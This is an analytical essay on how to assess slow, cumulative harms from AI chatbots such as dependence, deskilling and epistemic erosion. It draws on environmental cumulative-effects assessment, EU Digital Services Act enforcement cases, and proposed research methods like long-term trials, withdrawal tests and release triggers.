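Specialists have criticised cumulative effects assessment for decades. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, Duinker and Greig wrote that the practice was "in dire straits" and had not delivered the promised protection. They identified six problems, including assessing cumulative effects one project at a time, focusing on getting projects approved instead of sustaining ecosystems, and poorly understanding ecological thresholds.

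In Canada, the company seeking approval had to assess cumulative effects. In the valley example, the mining company would have to predict how its rivals' plans would affect the caribou, but it could not stop those plans. It could also truthfully say that its mine caused less than 3% of the total disturbance. Monique Dubé of the Canadian Rivers Institute concludes in *Assessing Cumulative Effects of Canadian Waters* that assessments run by applicants failed to track and predict accumulating change against limits.

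A poor choice of baseline can hide much of the damage. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the biologist Daniel Pauly argues that each generation of fisheries scientists tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of its own careers as normal, and so forgets earlier losses. If the assessor in the valley took today's landscape as the baseline, they would record a fall in undisturbed land from 700 to 690 square kilometres, or 1.4%, and leave out the 300 already lost. AI developers face the same choice when they decide which earlier model to compare a new one with.

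Thresholds also give companies seeking approval a strong reason to dispute close results. The three new projects would leave the caribou with 645 square kilometres, and biologists estimate that the herd needs 650. If that estimate were 1% too high, the herd would have enough land.

Later reviews found little improvement. Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2016), in *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways*, wrote that after 25 years of effort, understanding remained weak and progress slow. Some people treated the assessment as a legal formality that got in the way of finishing a project's review. Blakley's review of the international literature, *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, found that the subject was still poorly understood in 2018 and that practitioners in many regions needed better guidance. Canada had a practitioners' guide by 1999 and issued new *Technical Guidance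 for Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects* (2018), so a lack of guidance cannot fully explain the problem there.

These criticisms come largely from a small group of Canadian specialists who often work together, so the criticisms are not fully independent of one another. They also rest mostly on experience and reviews of practice, and do not measure how much worse off habitats would have been without any assessment. Still, in the Irish and British Columbian cases, officials missed cumulative damage in much the way the specialists describe.

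### Applying the steps to AI

An assessor could follow the same six steps for a slow harm from AI. The table compares the caribou with a skill that AI might erode, the ability of newly qualified accountants to find errors without AI.

| Step | Caribou | Accountants | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to protect | The herd | The ability to find errors without AI | People disagree about which skills are worth keeping |
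| Set boundaries | The valley, until 30 years from now | One country's new accountants over 20 years | School and other software also affect the skill |
| Set a baseline | The valley before industry | Test scores from before AI was common | Many professions have no such scores |
| Add up the causes | Roads, farms, wells and planned projects | Every AI product that accountants use | Nobody has a full list, and the effects may overlap |
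| Compare with a threshold | 650 square kilometres | The lowest acceptable pass rate | Nobody has agreed on a test or a pass rate |
| Assign responsibility | The authority that grants permits | Developers, employers and professional bodies | No single authority approves all the products |

The comparison with AI is weakest where environmental assessors use a map to set the limits of a study. A mine stays in one valley, but a company can release a model in dozens of countries on the same day, and that model may affect accountants, schoolchildren and voters. Limiting the study to one profession makes it manageable but can miss earlier effects. For example, a study of accounting software would not show if an accountant had lost practice at arithmetic years earlier by using a chatbot for homework.

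An assessor can look up mines and wells in permit records, but AI has no shared registry of releases and their uses. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but that list would not show which accountants use them or for what. Some companies build AI into ordinary accounting software, and people can run downloaded models on their own computers without telling anyone.

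Even with a complete list, the effects would be hard to add. If a mine and a gas field occupy different land, an assessor can add their areas. But suppose two AI products are each used by 40% of accountants, and using either one lowers a person's chance of passing the test by 20 percentage points, with no further loss from using both. The average pass rate falls by 16 points if no one uses both products, but by 8 points if the same people use both.

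The assessor would also need an agreed indicator. Biologists who disagree about how much land caribou need can still measure the land in the same way. Accountants could probably agree on a test of skill at finding errors, since their profession already sets examinations. Agreeing on one would be much harder for shared knowledge or human influence over the state, where researchers disagree about what to measure.

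Some steps may be easier with AI. Developers can see how people use their products daily, while a mining company cannot watch every caribou. They can also change a model after release, which is usually quicker than restoring a forest. Researchers can randomly assign some trainees to work without AI for a few months to separate AI's effect from other causes, whereas ecologists can rarely find an identical valley for comparison.

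Assigning responsibility remains the hardest step. The majority in *Seven County* reasoned that the railway board was not responsible for effects it had no power to prevent, and an AI developer could make the same argument about its rivals' products. But a developer does control its own series of models. Requiring it to add up their effects would be like Ireland's rule on adjacent planting, which was a useful minimum but missed the combined effects of planting by different developers.

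Legal scholars have already proposed adapting NEPA's environmental impact assessments to computing. Michael Froomkin's *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015) recommends such assessments for surveillance. Andrew Selbst's *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017) proposes that police forces publish an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting software that predicts crime. Selbst's statement would examine a particular technology, so it would not by itself capture the combined effect of many products from many companies.

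Specialists in cumulative effects increasingly favour regional assessment, in which a public body studies a whole area before companies propose individual projects. For AI, the closest equivalent to a region may be a profession or a school system. An accounting institute could test its new members' skills without AI every year, whichever AI products they normally used. It could detect a decline in their skills without knowing each developer's share of it, and respond by requiring more practice without AI. However, it could not make a developer change its model, and most people who use chatbots for advice or companionship do not belong to such an institution.

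## What the EU's platform law shows about assessing diffuse harm

Since 2023, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law on online platforms and search engines, has required the largest services to assess gradual harm to all their users, including people with no professional body to look after them. The law's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and supervises them itself. By the end of August 2026 it had designated 28, including ChatGPT.

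### What the Act requires every year

Each company must look for "systemic risks" that come from its service's design, its algorithms or the way people use it. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that these include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. A company cannot wait for proof of damage before assessing these effects, because the Act covers foreseeable ones. The Act also covers risks from how a service is used, so it avoids the difficulty in the Irish case, where the Commission could not show that years of sheep grazing were a "project".

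| Article | Duty | When |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The company assesses systemic risks | Within four months of designation, then at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
| 35 | The company takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds | Continuously |
| 37 | The company pays for an independent audit | At least once a year |
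| 40 | The company gives data to regulators and to approved ("vetted") researchers who study systemic risks, and lets other researchers use public data | On request |
| 42 | The company publishes its assessment, its safeguards, the audit and its response, but may remove confidential passages | Within three months of receiving the audit |

The Act treats irreversibility differently from how OpenAI and Meta do. A recital, which is an explanatory paragraph before the articles, suggests that companies judging how serious a risk is consider whether the harm is irreversible, how many people it could affect, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. A permanent harm can therefore rank higher, but companies must assess the listed risks even if their effects are slow and repairable. OpenAI and Meta's timing condition would exclude such effects from the start.

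The Act can include a longer list of risks because finding one has milder consequences. A company that finds a risk must reduce it by proportionate means, whereas OpenAI may have to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold.

The duty to assess new features before launch had an early success. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for activities such as watching videos and inviting friends. The European Commission suspected that these rewards could be addictive and that TikTok had not assessed this risk before launch. It opened a case on 22 April and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and on 5 August the Commission accepted its binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

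This failure was unusually easy to check, because it only required knowing whether TikTok had an assessment by the launch date. A company that gave its chatbot a long-term memory might face the same question. But a product can also become more absorbing through hundreds of small adjustments to an algorithm, and perhaps none of them would count as critical on its own.

### What the published reports contain

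Companies published their first assessments and audits in late 2024 and began publishing the third round in late 2026. The usual method resembles a corporate risk register. A company rates how severe and likely each risk is, lists its safeguards, and judges how much risk remains.

Such ratings can hide gradual change. Suppose a platform rates compulsive use by teenagers as "likely" when 2% of them use it compulsively. If the share rises to 3% the next year, 50% more teenagers have the problem, but "likely" may still be the correct rating.

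Some of the latest reports do cover slow harms. Google, for instance, added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But a company may count its own activity without measuring effects on users. TikTok, for example, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. This figure does not show what share of AI-generated videos TikTok missed, or whether viewers became worse at recognising what was real.

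The Commission wanted outsiders to be able to compare risk assessments from year to year. Scott and Jahangir found that this had become harder because Meta, TikTok, Bing, Shein and others had changed how they scored risks. Meta also merged its reports on Facebook and Instagram and cut their combined length by 45%. Readers therefore have no constant scale for judging whether a risk on Instagram has grown since the first round. The Act requires a new assessment every year but no fixed baseline, so a company can comply for years without showing whether its risks have changed.

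Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that pay them. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that AliExpress had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. For the second year in a row, FTI also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors.

However, auditors gave no opinion on some of the most disputed subjects. KPMG did not judge TikTok's measures to protect minors because regulators were already investigating them, and Deloitte left out seven risks at Shein for a similar reason. The auditors argued that regulators had information that auditors could not see. Their reasoning is understandable, but it means an investigation lasting several years can interrupt the yearly audit of the harm being investigated.

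In March 2025, a coalition of civil-society groups coordinated by the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe also complained that the first reports focused mainly on what users post and too little on how services are designed.

Duffy (2026) reports in *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* that researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested the tools meant to protect young people on Instagram and found that 66% either did not work or were too hard for a young person to find. The researchers also criticised time reminders that teenagers could easily dismiss. Meta replied that the reminders worked as intended and that parents could set strict limits. A risk assessment that only listed these tools as safeguards would not have revealed the problem.

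### The cases on addictive design

Addictive design has no precise legal definition. Isola (2026) describes it in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* as a combination of features, personal data and algorithms that keeps people using a service for as long as possible. Endless feeds remove natural stopping points, and notifications bring people back. Not knowing when the next interesting video or "like" will come also encourages users to continue, as it does with a slot machine.

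The table shows the main cases on addictive design and every fine under the Act, as of 6 November 2026.

| Service | Subject | Case opened | Preliminary finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | Rewards for using the app | 22 April 2024 | None | TikTok withdrew the rewards; binding commitments on 5 August 2024 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | No final decision |
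| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 | No final decision |
| Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | 16 May 2024 | 10 July 2026 | No final decision |
| Shein | Rewards for activity, among other subjects | 17 February 2026 | None | No final decision |
| X | Transparency | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | €120 million fine on 5 December 2025 |
| Temu | Assessment of risks from illegal products | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | €200 million fine on 28 May 2026 |
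| AliExpress | Illegal and unsafe products | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | €550 million fine on 20 July 2026 |

The Commission does not have to prove that a design has caused permanent damage. It objected that Meta had ignored available information about how long minors spend on its apps at night, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*. Night-time use is a warning sign that Meta could track from month to month, though it does not measure lasting harm. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations less focused on engagement.

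The finding on TikTok's "rabbit holes" comes closest to the harm that Li and colleagues describe. One video about sadness or weight loss may do no damage, but the feed offers more of whatever a person watches. The Commission says this repeated exposure could worsen anxiety or an existing eating disorder, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. It found that TikTok's "not interested" button did too little because the algorithm gave more weight to viewing time than to users' stated wishes. Possible remedies include regular testing of the algorithm.

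Both companies can still contest these findings. Meta says the Commission has not properly considered its accounts for teenagers, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day. In February, TikTok called the finding on addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

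Enforcement has been slow. The Commission took almost two years to reach a preliminary view on TikTok's addictive design and almost 26 months on Meta's. A harm that doubled every year would have grown about fourfold in that time. By July 2026, two American juries had already found that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users, in cases about many of the same features.

The record on public debate is similar. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case against Meta that covered disinformation, the visibility of political content, and how users report illegal posts. Meta's commitments on reporting became binding on 30 November 2026, and it must now let users reach the reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The parts of the case about disinformation and political content are still open, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook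 and Instagram moderation*.

### What counts as an adequate assessment

All three fines, which total €870 million, concern transparency or illegal products, not slow harms to users' minds or public debate. The Temu case is still important for slow harms because the Commission fined the company for the quality of its risk assessment.

The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys* reports that Temu, an online marketplace, relied on general information about online shopping and neglected evidence about its own service. Temu also failed to examine properly whether its recommendations and its payments to influencers helped illegal products spread. An independent organisation bought products from the site for the Commission. A very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys were dangerous.

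Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it concerned the company's first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*. This is also a weakness in the process, because by the time the Commission had punished an inadequate assessment, the company could claim it was out of date.

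Temu must now analyse risks specific to its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its safeguards work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). If the Commission applied the same standard to a chatbot, the company would need evidence about its own users, not just general research on loneliness, to dismiss the risk of emotional dependence.

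In November 2026, the Commission also preliminarily found that Temu had not increased inspections and human moderators as fast as its listings had grown. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the case. The Commission's reasoning fits cumulative harm well. If 1 in 1,000 chatbot conversations harmed the user, doubling the number of conversations would double the harm, even if the chatbot became no worse.

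But the comparison with Temu is limited because no test for dependence or distrust works as quickly as one for a charger. A charger passes or fails within hours, so investigators could check Temu's assessment against the facts. The Commission can use warning signs such as night-time use to decide that a company should act, but these signs will not show how much harm the company has prevented.

So far, the companies' assessments have provided little evidence about slow harms. More useful evidence has come from regulators and outside researchers who tested products, examined usage data or tried out the safeguards. The duty to write an assessment, which Temu broke, is still useful because the Commission can fine a company for ignoring evidence in its assessment.

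### What OpenAI must assess

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a figure of 185.6 million for the six months to September. No other standalone chatbot was on the Commission's list of designated services in early November, although an investigation of X covers its chatbot, Grok.

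The law has lagged behind use, even with a simple numerical threshold. ChatGPT search had 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. By September 2025 the six-month average was about 120 million, far above the threshold, but the new duties do not apply until January 2027.

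OpenAI must then assess the spread of illegal content and ChatGPT's effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment must also cover advertising and should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers.

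It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this includes. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. But ChatGPT may never run a search when someone asks for comfort after a break-up or for a verdict on a quarrel. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess. If the Commission decided that only the search function is covered, the assessment could leave out the long private conversations where dependence is most likely to develop.

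Even on the broader view, the Act would cover the four disputed harms unevenly.

- **Manipulation** fits well where it affects elections, civic debate or users' well-being.
- **Epistemic erosion** fits partly. The Act does not require an intention to deceive, but the erosion would probably have to damage public debate.
- **Deskilling** is not a named risk. A decline in children's learning might count as a negative effect on minors, but an accountant's loss of skill has no obvious place.
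- **Gradual disempowerment** fits only where it affects something on the list, such as elections or fundamental rights. Workers' loss of bargaining power probably does not.

The public may have to wait for the results. Companies designated in April 2023 had to complete their first assessments that August but published them only in late 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear in spring 2028.

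Researchers could learn more by requesting data. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is using its access as a vetted researcher to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news sites. This is a slow, diffuse harm, and the group does not have to rely on Google's own assessment. Similar access to ChatGPT's data could show whether people return more often or have longer conversations over the years, but not whether the people themselves had changed. Public data would help little because most chatbot conversations are private.

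### Harms spread over many services

Each company has to assess only its own service. Suppose a teenager's sleep starts to suffer after two hours a day on apps, and the teenager spends 45 minutes a day on each of four. The total is three hours, but each company can truthfully report that its own app takes up well under two. The mine in the caribou valley was part of the same problem, since no single project there destroyed the habitat.

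The Act partly solves this problem. A board of national regulators must work with the Commission to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks across the largest services. Vetted researchers can also request data from several companies and study the combined data. But nobody has to calculate the total harm or set a limit on it, and the companies' different scoring methods make their reports hard to combine. The Commission could require all four apps to introduce breaks, which might help even if nobody knows each app's share of the harm. It would still have to build a separate case against each company that refused.

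The size threshold leaves another gap. Ten companion chatbots with 10 million European users each could together reach as many as 100 million people, but none would be large enough for designation. National authorities would supervise them under lighter rules, which do not require a yearly assessment of systemic risks.

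## Proposals for assessing how harm builds up

The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess certain harms each year but largely lets them choose how. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure slower changes, and some have run small pilots. Simulations could be run in the weeks before a release, while the largest human studies would take most of a year and need thousands of people.

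| Proposal | What it measures | When, and who could do it | Gradual harm it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated histories | Whether a model behaves worse over many sessions with an artificial user | Before release; developers or outside evaluators | Manipulation, emotional reliance |
| Randomised trials lasting months | How a chatbot, or one of its features, changes people | During a limited release or later; universities or developers | Manipulation, emotional reliance, deskilling |
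| Panels across model versions | How the same people change over the years | Every few months after release; public research bodies | Emotional reliance, deskilling, epistemic erosion |
| Withdrawal tests | How people manage without AI, and how fast they recover | Once or twice a year; schools, employers, professional bodies | Deskilling, loss of human oversight |
| Cumulative limits | Total change since a fixed date | At every release; developers or a regulator | Any harm with an agreed measure |
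| Pooled indicators | Combined figures for many developers' products | Every year; a public body | Epistemic erosion, gradual disempowerment |
| Triggers | Whether new evidence has passed a level set in advance | When the evidence arrives; developers or a regulator | Whichever harm the trigger names |

### Simulated histories

Families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance and lost sleep, and rarely a single catastrophic reply, according to *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026). Evaluators can look for such patterns before release by simulating a history of conversations, usually with a second AI model playing the user, and checking how the tested model's replies change over time.

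Li and colleagues suggest varying how often the user repeats a request, the order in which the user reveals personal details, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. Evaluators can then check whether the model's answers become more certain about a question that remains unsettled, or mention a user's weakness in an unrelated conversation.

The same words can mean different things depending on how much time passes between them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Within one conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions it may point to a serious problem. The amount of text is similar in both cases, so a model that judges time by the length of the text could miss the difference.

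*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) uses histories of 10 to 50 sessions, each at least a simulated day apart. In some sessions the user learns of new evidence, while sessions without new evidence test whether the model nudges the user towards another view. This separates people who change their minds for a reason from people who drift. The models that personalised their answers most were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept closest to the facts missed genuine changes of mind.

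Many tests are much shorter. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a simulated user puts growing pressure on a chatbot, for instance by becoming more attached to it, but no conversation lasts more than 12 turns. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses the simpler method of showing a model different amounts of an earlier conversation and comparing its replies.

Long histories are feasible to generate. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) uses 909 generated histories, each covering 700 to 1,500 days, to test how AI systems should handle outdated memories. Making them realistic is harder. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated people drift into implausible situations and fall into stereotypes, and that they cannot reveal a kind of harm missing from the simulator's training data. In *E2Sim* (2026), Gong, Yin and colleagues try to improve realism by letting a simulated person's goals and circumstances change, then checking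 that events follow coherently. *AI Psychosis* (2026) bases its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts.

Li and colleagues point out that even a realistic simulation cannot show that people would become dependent. It can show that a model keeps encouraging dependence, which is reason enough to fix the model before release. A good result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because real users may react differently from simulated ones.

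### The size of a human trial

A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot changes people. According to Mitchell and colleagues, existing trials have lasted between three and 12 weeks. To find small effects, researchers need many more participants than most of these trials had. The number of people in each of two groups is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, each group needs about 1,570 people. If 30% drop out, researchers must recruit 2,240 per group, or 4,480 in total. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many.

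An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small for one person but can matter across a population. Suppose scores for dependence follow a bell curve and the top 2% of users are harmfully dependent. If everyone's score rose by 0.1 standard deviations, about 2.5% would be above the same cutoff, which is roughly 500,000 more people among 100 million users.

Keeping participants in a study for a year is difficult. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. About a year later, only 439 of them, or 37%, answered again. At that rate, a year-long trial would have to recruit about 4,230 people per group. Recruiting more people would not remove the bias if those who left differed from those who stayed, so some of the money might be better spent on persuading participants to stay.

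If each participant cost $300 in payments and chatbot access, and staff cost $700,000, the trial with 30% dropout would cost about $2 million and the year-long one about $3.2 million. These prices are invented, but if they are roughly right, a large developer could probably afford several such trials, while a university department might struggle to pay for one.

A trial also needs a comparison group without a chatbot to show whether chatbots cause changes in their users over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a study of personalised chatbots in which people in every group felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the sessions went on. A trial that only compared one chatbot with another could show no difference between the groups even though both had changed.

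Researchers shouldn't rely only on what participants report. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that long-term harms differ in kind from those of a single conversation, partly because people may not notice them. Skill tests or reports from friends could reveal changes that participants have missed.

### When the model changes during the study

A trial that takes one month to recruit people, follows them for six months, checks on them a month later and needs two more months for analysis will take ten months in total. If the developer releases a model every three months, three newer versions will be out before anyone sees the results.

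Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by testing a design feature instead of a model version. They could turn long-term memory on for one group and off for the other, then give both groups every update on the same day. The difference between the groups would show the average effect of memory across all the versions. When another model came out, the developer could run a short test to check whether it used memory similarly, and repeat the long trial only if it did not. Li and colleagues recommend varying one such feature while keeping the others similar.

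A trial can also cover a whole model family, with one group using whichever version is current and the other using none. But if a new version arrives in everyone's sixth month, researchers cannot tell whether a rise in dependence comes from the new version or from six months of use. They can separate the two effects by adding new participants every three months, because those who join later will have used the models for less time when the new version arrives.

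Panel studies follow people instead of products, so they can continue through any number of releases. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up on a 2024 experiment by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 participants used one of four companies' chatbots every day for five weeks. It surveyed participants again about a year later to find out what predicted problematic use. With about 22 people per chatbot, the study was too small to compare the products reliably, but a larger panel could do so if it recorded which versions people used.

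A panel must also keep adding newcomers. Yao tracked 1,712 Codeforces users who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release, and they did not move towards the style of practice associated with AI. The change came mainly from people who joined later and already practised differently, so a panel of only established users would have missed it.

### Taking the AI away

In a withdrawal test, researchers measure a skill, let people use AI for a time, remove it and measure the skill again. If they skip the final measurement, they can easily overestimate what people have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people consistently performed better with AI than they did later without it.

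Withdrawal tests have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues found a loss in performance, but in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who lost access to AI did no worse than the control group, and those with less education did slightly better. Both experiments measured performance soon after AI access ended, so neither shows how a skill changes over months.

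To find out whether a loss is reversible, researchers would have to keep testing people's skills while they practised without AI. Suppose two groups of trainee accountants each find 80% of the errors in a set of accounts, and one group then works with AI for six months. Tested without AI, that group now finds 68%, while the other still finds 80%. After four weeks of practice without AI, the first group reaches 77%, regaining 9 of the 12 points it lost. If it were still at 68% after months of practice, the loss would look much more permanent. Such results would help OpenAI and Meta apply their timing condition to deskilling.

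Researchers would need more care with emotional reliance, because suddenly removing a companion could distress someone who depends on it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a gentler approach, in which people used the chatbot Replika or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, researchers asked whether they had carried on, for how long and how it had affected them.

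Institutions could run the test as a drill. A hospital department might work without its AI system for a day, with the system on standby, and record which tasks slowed down or stopped. The drill would show whether staff could still make the decisions they had handed over to the system, but not whether competition or cost would prevent the hospital from returning those decisions to staff permanently.

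### Limits on the total

A cumulative limit, like the 50% rule in the earlier chatbot example, needs a fixed baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to base release decisions only on comparisons with existing models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

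The details of a limit can defeat its purpose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out a threshold for the speed of a company's AI progress, which a new model crosses if

*r*(now) / *r*(start) ≥ 5, and at least three months have passed since the previous model

where *r*(now) is the current rate of improvement and *r*(start) is a fixed earlier rate. A company that released a model every month could never cross this threshold, however fast it progressed. The paper's solution is to measure progress since an earlier model that is at least three months old. A limit on dependence would need a similar rule. Otherwise a company could replace each model before anyone had used it for long enough to study.

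A limit should also cover the number of people harmed. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that some risks, such as bad health advice, are likely to grow with the number of users. If a product's share of dependent users fell from 3% to 2% while its users grew from 100 million to 200 million, the product would have improved, but a million more people would be dependent on it.

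### Pooled indicators

An industry-wide limit requires comparable figures, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies share no common baseline. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to a pooled indicator, a public platform, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They scored ten models on the same 809 measures. In learning, for example, a model scores well if it guides a student's reasoning and badly if it does the student's work without teaching anything.

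The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. An AI judge gave the scores, and a majority of expert reviewers agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they checked. The conversations lasted only six turns, so the platform can be used to compare how models behave but can't be used to measure how their effects build up.

Developers would have to count the same things, such as the share of users who talk to a chatbot late at night, to pool evidence about individual users. A public body still could not add up the companies' figures, because one person may use several chatbots. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) describes ten people who used several in everyday life. A representative survey would avoid double counting by asking each person about every chatbot they use. The indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose for culture and politics cover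 society as a whole, so a statistics office could collect many of them without the developers' help.

### Reopening a release decision

Under a trigger, a company would have to reconsider a release if monitoring results passed a level the company had set in advance. For example, a company could promise to review a product within 60 days if more than 3% of long-term users became harmfully dependent on it, and then to change the product, restrict it or publish the reasons for doing neither.

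The trigger has to allow for chance. If the true rate were 2.8%, about 23% of surveys with 3,800 people would still put it above 3%. If the developer acted only after two separate surveys in a row passed 3%, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 5%, but a real problem would continue until the second survey. One survey might be enough to justify a minor change, such as turning memory off by default, but withdrawing a product that helps many people would need stronger evidence.

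Triggers work less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a comparison at the time of release does not show how much harm may follow, and it recommends continuous monitoring of the most capable models. But a developer cannot take back downloaded copies, so a trigger could affect only the developer's next release. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models.

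### Objections

Long studies could keep useful products from people. If a developer has to wait ten months for a trial before releasing a good AI tutor, some students will miss the chance to learn from it this year. Li and colleagues propose that evidence should scale with the claim a company makes for its product. Under that rule, a translation app might need only tests of its output, while a homework helper would need a withdrawal test and a companion for daily use would need a long trial. The developer could sometimes release the product before the trial ended, starting with easily reversible safeguards while the evidence came in.

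A company could exploit the rule by claiming very little, for example by selling an assistant for office work while millions of people turn to it for comfort. The required evidence should depend on how people use a product as well as on what the company says it is for. Li and colleagues also want companies to state which settings, groups of people and periods their evidence covers, which would make gaps between the evidence and actual use easier to see.

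Harm is also hard to attribute to a particular product, because people in a trial's comparison group may use a rival's chatbot. If 30% of them did and were affected just as much, the measured effect would shrink from 0.1 to 0.07 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 3,200 people per group to detect it. Random assignment can still show how much one product or feature adds to the harm, which is enough to justify changing it, even if nobody can work out how much each of ten developers contributed to a national decline in skill.

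Long-term monitoring could harm users if companies built detailed records of their private lives. Li and colleagues recommend getting users' consent, collecting as little data as possible and deleting it quickly. Many of the proposed studies don't need conversations, because they can measure people directly with a skills test or survey. In the Replika trial, researchers waited until the end to ask for permission to collect the conversations, partly so that people would talk naturally. People who agree to share private conversations may differ from those who refuse, so protecting privacy can make the evidence less complete.

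A company can also dismiss results that arrive after it has retired the model. *BeliefShift*, published in March 2026, tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Studying features rather than individual models reduces this problem. A regulator could reduce it further by assuming that a finding applies to the next model until the developer shows that the relevant behaviour has changed. Old results can also still help the people who used the old model.

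Defenders of a short list will worry most that this work would take effort away from work on catastrophic risks. The two kinds of testing need mostly different specialists, because a trial of dependence needs psychologists and survey researchers rather than biologists and security experts, but they would still compete for money and senior managers' attention. A small company that could afford only one should test whether its model helps people make pandemic weapons, because it may be unable to correct a mistake there after release. Public bodies could run many of the slower studies, but they would need the developer's cooperation to randomise a feature such as memory or learn which version each person used.
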